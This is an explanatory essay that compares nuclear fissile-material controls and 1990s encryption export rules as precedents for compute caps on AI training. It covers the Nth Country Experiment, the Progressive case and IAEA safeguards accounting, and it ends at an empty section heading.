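# Nuclear and cryptographic precedents for controls that outlast the spread of know-how

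## What the question is and the terms it needs

Governments have often tried to keep a dangerous technology from spreading after the science behind it became public. Two of the best-known attempts, over nuclear weapons and strong encryption, ended differently. The principles of nuclear weapon design have been public for decades, but every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a small number of governments still hold most of these materials. The principles of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, also became public. The United States had long restricted exports of encryption products, but it dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

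Artificial intelligence has revived interest in both cases. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the specialised chips that AI developers use, and some researchers want an international limit on the computing power used to train an AI model. Writers on AI policy have drawn on both precedents, including Vermeer (2024) in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research institute RAND.

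Saying that bomb material stayed "controlled" means only that a few governments own most of it and guard it themselves, while international inspectors check what most other countries have. According to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Some 1,100 tonnes of that uranium was in weapons or available for them, and no international body monitors it. Countries without nuclear weapons had only about 4 tonnes of the uranium, all under safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material.

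### Knowledge, inputs and products

A government that wants to slow a technology down can restrict the knowledge behind it, the inputs needed to build it, or the finished product.

American encryption rules of the mid-1990s applied to knowledge as well as products. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes controls on both encryption products and "technical data", a category for information about cryptography that nobody had yet built into a product. An engineer could need a licence to send a description abroad, even without any software.

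Safeguards are a control on an input. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the model for agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a country accept safeguards on all the "source or special fissionable material" (roughly, the uranium and plutonium) in its peaceful nuclear activities. Inspectors account for this material by the kilogram and do not track what the country's physicists know.

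The same American encryption rules provide an example of a control on a product. A vendor could export a mass-market program fairly freely if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, but generally needed a licence from the State Department to export a stronger version.

Someone who leaks a secret still has it, and so does everyone who hears it, but a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. People can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and their supply chain is very concentrated.

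These categories sometimes overlap, though. A chip is a product to the company that sells it and an input to the company that trains a model on it. Encryption software is a finished product, but anyone with one copy can make another, so restricting it comes close to restricting knowledge. It also runs on an ordinary computer, so there is no special input to license. A trained AI model is also a file that can be copied.

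Know-how includes both what documents record and tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and personal contact and that documents do not fully convey. In the 1970s American officials came to think that export controls should focus on know-how. The 1976 Bucy Report declared, "Technology is not science and it is not products", and defined technology as the specific knowledge of how to design and manufacture products. The Defense Department based a new list of critical technologies on the report. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls, describes how the list of restricted items grew once officials tried to control manufacturing know-how, which serves both civilian and military purposes.

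### What a bomb, an encryption key and an AI model require

A nuclear explosive works by fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom and splits it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, can sustain this chain reaction. Friess, Kütt and colleagues point out in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that all types of nuclear explosive, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons, depend on such material.

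Both materials are hard to obtain. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction. Enrichment raises that share, but it is difficult because it has to separate two forms of the same element with nearly identical properties. The IAEA treats uranium as directly usable in weapons from 20 per cent uranium-235 upwards, and weapon designers usually want more than 90. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium, and a heavily shielded plant then has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Both materials therefore require industrial facilities, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) accordingly treats the scarcity of usable material as the main constraint on building a bomb.

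An encryption key is a number that a program combines with a message to scramble it. In the kind of cipher discussed here, the same key turns the result back into the message. The method of scrambling can be entirely public. If the method has no flaw, a person without the key can do no better than try keys one after another. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work.

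A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which was already too few in the 1990s. The National Research Council reports that in January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested more than 830,000 keys a second and would have tested them all in 15 days. Testing every 56-bit key would have taken it 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, roughly 2,700 years, while the person using the longer key would hardly have noticed the extra work.

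A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Running the finished model doesn't change the weights and takes only the arithmetic needed to produce each answer.

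Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, but that the same model can then run on a cluster of only a few. A company with millions of users still needs many chips because it runs many copies, but someone who wants one copy needs only that small cluster. The weights of the largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, even if it is. This is the main reason people who want to limit AI by limiting hardware focus on training.

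### The compute cap, and why it would have to fall

A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute, on the amount of hardware that anyone may run unmonitored, or on both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025.

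The hardware limit reinforces the training limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) equates five H100s with 5,000 trillion operations a second, or 10¹⁵ for each chip. At full speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and real training never runs at full speed. A developer who wanted to break the training limit in secret would therefore have to train for years or break the hardware limit as well.

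Where to set the compute threshold is largely guesswork. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four name thresholds, and their outright bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low figure out of caution. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use when they wrote, exceeds that figure by a factor of about four.

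Advocates of the cap expect to have to lower it, wherever it starts. The cap limits operations, but they worry about capability, and the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps changing. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Suppose a capability takes *C* operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*g*ᵗ. With a threefold yearly gain, which is at the low end of published estimates, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP now would need less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and so would comply with a cap set at that level. To keep that capability out of reach, the cap has to fall by a factor of *g* every year.

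Models with similar capabilities can differ widely in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in one month would be extraordinary, so some of the gap must reflect differences between the two companies, and this comparison can't show how quickly training becomes more efficient.

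The hardware limit has to come down too, because a smaller cluster can now do what once took a large one. Scher and colleagues argue that if this trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, so that the limit does not have to keep falling. Others draw the opposite conclusion, including Hooker, who is quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) as considering fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

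### What would count as success

The question is whether a control on an input can still work when two conditions hold: know-how is widespread, and it keeps reducing how much of the input anyone needs. Once know-how is widespread, the input is almost the only thing a government can still control. If the amount needed keeps falling, smaller and smaller quantities matter, and eventually they are too small for anyone to track. A technology that met only the first condition would be weaker evidence about AI than it looks.

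The word "work" is vague because whether a control worked depends on its aim. *Hard Then, Harder Now* illustrates this with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies denied military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer, but the answer is less clear if the aim was to preserve a Western lead. The Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Four measures cover what people usually mean by "work".

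Prevention, the strictest standard, means that the target does not get the capability for as long as the control lasts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) applies this standard in arguing that American controls on chips and hardware will not, alone, prevent China from developing advanced AI further. A control could fail this standard and still do well on the other three.

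Delay means that the target gets the capability later than it otherwise would have. The National Research Council took one main purpose of the export rules on encryption to be "to delay the spread" of strong cryptography, and found that senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would shrink in the long run. So the eventual spread of strong encryption does not show whether the rules worked. That depends on how long they delayed it, which can only be judged against what would have happened without them, and nobody observed that. In 1996 few people abroad used encryption, but few Americans did either, even though no export rule restricted their use of it. The Council concluded that indifference and the controls probably both played a part.

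A control can also raise the target's costs. The target still succeeds, but has to pay smugglers, settle for inferior substitutes or build its own factories. Cost and delay often go together, but not always. A rich enough buyer may pay the higher price and lose no time, while a poorer one gives up.

Early detection means that other governments find out while they can still respond. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the formal objective of IAEA safeguards, which is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Detection is only as useful as the response to it, and it can lapse. In May 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched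 up to 60 per cent at 408.6 kilograms. By March 2026, after Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) listed the material as unsafeguarded.

For any of the four, one also has to specify against whom and for how long. In the 1990s the encryption rules held back ordinary commercial products abroad, while major powers wrote their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice. How long is enough also varies. Two extra years might justify an export rule meant to keep a military lead. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to hold worldwide, potentially for decades, so they would consider two years a failure.

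## Nuclear weapon design became public: the Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread but did not know how fast. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of others might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nobody had looked closely at how little a country would need to design a bomb. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, decided to find out whether published books and papers were enough.

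### Three physicists and a library

The laboratory gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular post at Livermore. None of them knew anything about weapons. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) lists their earlier subjects as radioactive decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium. They had to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield (the energy an explosion releases), such that a few bombs would change how other countries dealt with a small nation that had them.

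They could read only unclassified material, but there was a lot of it, because scientists had published heavily on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors since 1945. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), much of the useful material came from Atoms for Peace, the American programme to spread civilian nuclear energy.

A committee of senior Livermore staff supervised the work and stood in for the technicians that a real country would employ. When the physicists wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they sent the committee a written request, and it replied in writing, using only techniques from the open literature. The laboratory banned conversation because an expert's "raised eyebrows" might give something away. The committee also volunteered nothing, and W. J. Frank, the weapon designer who coordinated the correspondence, compared it to a New Englander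 who confirms that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the traveller is driving the wrong way.

Because the designers worked inside a weapons laboratory, they risked overhearing classified information. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes an account by one designer who heard a colleague in the next office start drawing on a blackboard, caught the word "detonation" and hurried out.

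Livermore had expected the project to last a year. The three physicists, mostly working part-time, handed in their final design in December 1966 after about three man-years of effort, much of it spent writing up the design. Livermore's specialists then conducted a hypothetical test, using computer programs the three had never seen to calculate how the device would have performed. The committee gave the physicists a party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", when the experiment formally ended on 10 April 1967.

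The laboratory judged that the design would have worked. Dobson later recalled Frank telling the designers that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. His recollection may not be exact, because he remembered hearing this only after their last briefing, in 1968, while Frank's report says the designers received their test results in 1967. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubted in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the design was a success at all. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed it had called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted", and in the pages then public only the designers vouched for it. Wellerstein guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

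The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, has since released documents that count against the broader doubt. In one, a State Department official tells colleagues that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". In another, Frank tells an audience of officials that the experiment's success is one of only two facts about it that are not secret. The calculated yield is still secret, so Wellerstein could be right about that.

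### What the plutonium would have cost

An appendix to Frank's report estimates what a country would have to spend to turn the design into a small arsenal. The major expense would be plutonium. Making about 50 kilograms a year would take a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process the uranium and the plutonium. Building them would cost about $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money, and running them would cost about $10 million a year, including the wages of several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium.

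The weapon factory would be more modest, with about ten buildings and 400 staff, and could make five to ten bombs a year. The appendix assumes that it would usually run only one shift a day because plutonium, which would also account for most of the cost, would arrive too slowly to justify more.

Three man-years of design work is very little compared with employing several hundred people every year. But $60 million was not an impossible sum for a government. Companies were already selling reactors on this scale, and the appendix lists a $60 million power reactor for Pakistan. The need to own a large industrial plant was therefore a greater barrier than the money. A country has to build such a plant or persuade someone to sell it one, and other governments have a good chance of noticing in either case. A seller can also insist on inspections under IAEA safeguards.

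The estimate is probably low. It assumes the country could buy any equipment on the world market, and it gives no construction time for the plants.

### What the experiment left out

Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore was selective in its hiring, especially of postdoctoral researchers, and he put the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. A small country might have found three people as good, but it would have needed them for other work too. The three also had Livermore's computers and some very capable people to carry out their requests.

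In other ways the experiment made the job harder. The designers could not discuss their ideas with the specialists who supported them, and Frank thought they missed this badly. They also chose the more difficult of the two approaches used in 1945, partly because it was more interesting, and wrote that they could have finished the other much sooner. The two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. It is therefore hard to say whether three man-years overstates or understates the design work.

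It is certainly too low for a bomb. The laboratory excluded the production of nuclear material and problems of engineering and fabrication, so the three never had to make anything. Wellerstein points out that a paper design is a very small part of the work of building a bomb, which also includes producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without a fatal accident.

### How much tacit knowledge slows a bomb programme

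MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, think much of the difficulty lies in the practical work that Livermore left out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, so a newcomer who can't learn from earlier designers has to work the skills out again. They conclude that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons, because if the present designers died without training successors, a later programme would have to reinvent much of their skill.

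Some of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb. In *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 book that reprints the argument, MacKenzie quotes Robert Oppenheimer's view in 1942 that the theoretical problems needed "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". The first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory's technical staff numbered about 3,000. It grew partly because Los Alamos had taken on plutonium purification, but the physicists had also badly underestimated the engineering.

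Copying was not easy for later programmes either. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Livermore could consult Los Alamos's files, but its first two tests failed in 1953, partly because it had deliberately tried something new.

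MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who insisted that their computer programs could not replace judgement. One counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, as MacKenzie partly concedes. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say that their craft needed practice. They also worked on highly refined weapons, and a crude one may require less judgement. The copying times are even weaker evidence, because Britain and the Soviet Union had to produce their own fissile material while they designed their bombs, and nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The four years of Soviet work are at least as good evidence that plutonium is hard to make as that a bomb design is hard to copy. The first tests outside the United States also all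 seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that only contact with earlier designers can teach the skill.

Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now they buy a machine. Would-be bomb builders can likewise buy computers and precision equipment that the Manhattan Project had to invent, and a civilian nuclear industry can teach their engineers to handle the materials.

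By 1991, however, some fifteen years after its programme began, Iraq still had neither a finished design nor enough fissile material for one bomb. It had bought specialised furnaces, presses and relevant software from abroad, and its scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly. MacKenzie attributes much of this failure to a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply the plutonium.

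Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper. That seems about right, because the lack makes a programme later and more expensive, but there is little sign that it has ever stopped a determined government that could get the material. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Their idea about tacit knowledge has lasted better as a way of thinking about disarmament. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

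### Trying to keep the knowledge secret

The United States guarded written knowledge about nuclear weapons, but it released a good deal at the start. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report was partly intended to keep the remaining information secret. It set out what scientists could now discuss, and its foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked prosecution.

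According to Dennis, the report contained much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium bomb, whose chemistry and machining were among the project's real secrets. It did disclose that the project had produced both materials. MacKenzie thinks this disclosure, along with the information Fuchs supplied, gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The most useful fact, that the bomb had gone off, was already public. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testifying in 1945 that this had been "the big secret".

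Congress then created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act. It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of fissile material, unless the government removes it from the category. Information normally becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

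Under the doctrine, whatever the three physicists at Livermore worked out from library books would legally be secret, so they needed security clearances. Someone suggested that the proper label for their briefing was "Unclassified-Restricted Data". The government still withholds their four-page bibliography, although the publications it lists were available to anyone at the time.

The main test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He said that he had used only unclassified sources and wanted to show that official secrecy was a sham. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. It argued in a brief, quoted in the New York Law Journal, that the information would remain Restricted Data even if it was Morland's "original work product".

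Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in late March. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let just anyone build one, because that required "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" as well as talented scientists. He accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually, but thought that delaying them could matter a great deal. He chose to risk wrongly restricting the press, which a court could later correct, rather than risk the irreversible harm of a nuclear war.

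The injunction lasted only a few months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the supposed secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to. The government had nothing left to protect, so it dropped the case. The appeals court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No higher court decided whether the born secret doctrine was constitutional.

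Going to court made matters worse for the government. It drew attention to Morland's article and, as MacKenzie notes, in effect confirmed some of his guesses. It also turned the search for hydrogen bomb information into a civil liberties cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed 1956 weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s readers could find hydrogen bomb design discussed in an illustrated coffee-table book. But building a hydrogen bomb still required a fission bomb to set it off, and therefore fissile material.

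## How fissile material is counted and controlled

Within months of Hiroshima, the United States was looking for a way to control bomb material. In January 1946 the Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what the country should propose to the United Nations. The committee passed the question to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its only physicist. In about seven weeks they produced what historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

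In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) did not expect secrecy to work, because competent scientists throughout the world already knew the main findings behind the bomb. Acheson's committee roughly estimated that if the United States told other governments enough to judge the plan, a country that could have built a bomb in five years might build one up to a year sooner.

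### A plan to own the uranium

The consultants looked for something scarcer than knowledge to control and chose uranium, the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. A reactor can also turn thorium, another heavy metal, into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both metals occur in relatively few places. One high official had reportedly predicted that scientists would soon get atomic energy from clay, which the consultants agreed would have made control far harder. They did not expect research to change uranium's role, and it has not done so in the eighty years since.

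The consultants first considered letting countries develop atomic energy and sending inspectors to check that nobody built bombs. They gave this up, concluding that a ban that relied only on inspection offered "no prospect of security". A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended to do with the plutonium. A single enrichment plant of the type then in use might need 300 inspectors. The consultants doubted that able people would take such dreary work. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind and could hardly look for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

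The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor. Countries would keep the activities they considered safe, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors. About half of all nuclear power would have come from the authority's own plants. The arrangement would have made cheating much easier to spot. Because only the authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else's mine would have been a violation, and nobody would have had to prove what the ore was for.

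The consultants were too optimistic about "denaturing" fuel, which meant mixing in material that spoiled it for bombs so that the authority could let countries use it fairly freely. They did warn that the line between safe and dangerous material would move. Denaturing works for uranium, which anyone can dilute with uranium-238, but it doesn't work well for plutonium. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary classes all plutonium as potential bomb material unless at least 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238, a share that plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel never comes close to.

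The plan was never tested because of political disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented a version to the United Nations in June 1946 and added punishments that no great power could veto. His version put controls first, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons before setting up controls.

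The order of the steps mattered because only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up its plants, while Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The consultants also wanted the United States to be "relatively secure" if the scheme collapsed. They accepted, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear", but Moscow would have had to take that on trust. Better terms probably would not have helped, since Stalin's bomb programme was well under way.

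### What governments built instead

Under the system that developed later, countries own their nuclear plants and international inspectors check them, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. The IAEA, founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy as well as police it, owns no mines and runs no reactors. Its first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only the facilities and materials that a country had agreed to submit.

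The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made safeguards coverage much wider. It recognised the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, the five recognised powers voluntarily offer some of their civilian plants for inspection, and countries outside the treaty accept inspection only of specified items.

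Exporters added controls of their own. The treaty forbids members to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. In 1971 a group of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, began drawing up a "trigger list" of the items this rule covers. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, which the IAEA first circulated in 1978, cover the same kind of equipment and call for special restraint in exporting enrichment plants. A second part, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also help a bomb programme. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export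 licences.

In principle, safeguards applied to all of a country's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors checked only the material the country had declared, at the sites it had declared. Iraq kept its declared material in order and built a weapons programme elsewhere, which became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) therefore treat safeguards before 1991 as a separate stage in their history of the system.

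The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform called Programme 93+2. Inspectors had mostly checked whether a country's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was really there. Under the reform, they would also check whether it was complete. Some of the new measures needed more legal authority than the IAEA had, so in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that countries can choose to sign. Those that do must report on many more activities, including their uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places.

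By the end of June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. But international safeguards don't cover most of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, because most of it belongs to nuclear-armed states. According to IPFM, they cover only about 8 of the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 165 of the 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The plutonium figure includes 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor but probably no longer inspects.

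### How inspectors check a country's account

Safeguards begin when a country declares to the IAEA what nuclear facilities it has, how each is laid out, and how much nuclear material it holds and in what form. It has to submit preliminary details of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings and can keep doing so until the plant is dismantled, because a hidden pipe or an extra room could let the operator remove material.

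Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Ore and rough concentrate come under lighter reporting rules, so the modern system begins later than the 1946 plan, which started at the mine.

The country then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. It divides each plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves them, and takes stock periodically. Inspectors compare the stock that the books predict with the stock that is actually there:

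*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

How well inspectors can account for fissile material depends on its form. Fuel rods and sealed cans are separate items, so inspectors can count them and measure a random sample. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium, and someone has emptied eight. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can, inspectors have to check about 250. For a 20 per cent chance, they need to check only 28. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90 and 20 per cent as the "high" and "low" levels the agency uses to plan such samples.

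Uranium and plutonium are much harder to count in plants that handle them as powder, liquid or gas, because no measurement is exact and some material always sticks to the pipes. The recorded and measured amounts therefore rarely match, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error of its yearly balance is 1 per cent of that, or 8 kilograms. The IAEA usually wants false alarms in no more than 5 per cent of cases. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it can raise an alarm only when more than about 13 kilograms seem to be missing. A thief who took 8 kilograms over the year would set off that alarm only about one time in four. To catch such a theft nine times out of ten, the plant would have to cut its standard error to about a third of 1 per cent.

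This is why the IAEA does not rely on accounts alone. Inspectors seal containers and doors so they can tell if somebody has opened them, and install cameras to record storage areas and fuel ponds between visits. If a seal is intact, they don't need to remeasure the material behind it. During visits they weigh containers, check the records, measure radiation, and send small samples to laboratories.

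Inspectors also assume that a cheat will try to deceive them. The glossaries describe operators who falsify records, tamper with cameras, or replace fuel with dummies. An operator might also borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both plants at once or arriving at short notice.

Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for undeclared material. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium releases tiny particles, which settle on nearby surfaces and are hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse individual particles. If a plant has declared only 5 per cent enrichment, a particle enriched to 60 per cent needs an explanation. Inspectors can take samples wherever they have access, and the Additional Protocol gives them access to more places.

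At the end of each year, the IAEA assesses what it can conclude about each country. For 2024, it reached a conclusion on 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 still had an outdated version of the simplified rules for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any the country may not have declared. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states have received that finding and that evaluation continues for 63 more.

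All of this depends on the country's cooperation. Inspectors can't force their way in, and Iran has kept them away from the sites that Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

### How much material matters, and how fast

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA had to decide how much missing material would be serious. It calls this amount a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which nobody can use directly in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

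The figures allow for material lost during manufacture, so a bomb could contain less. Some specialists consider them too high because an experienced designer could manage with less. They are best treated as a working convention for deciding how closely inspectors should measure.

The IAEA sets its deadlines by estimating how long a country would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb:

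| Material | Time to make metal parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | one month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | one month |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | one year |

The IAEA can allow itself more time for detection in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Its detection goals largely determine how often inspectors visit.

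The times in the middle column assume that a country already has the know-how and factories it needs, has practised with harmless substitutes, and has built and tested every other part of the bomb. Few countries would meet all these conditions. Because of this assumption, inspectors never relied on ignorance of bomb design, so the system is robust to the kind of knowledge that the Livermore physicists found in a library.

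But the deadlines are less cautious than the assumptions behind them. A country that diverted plutonium metal could have finished weapon parts in ten days, and the IAEA would meet its goal even if it took thirty days to notice. The ten-day estimate leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, so other governments might still have some time to respond, but probably very little.

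### Why inspectors watch low-enriched uranium

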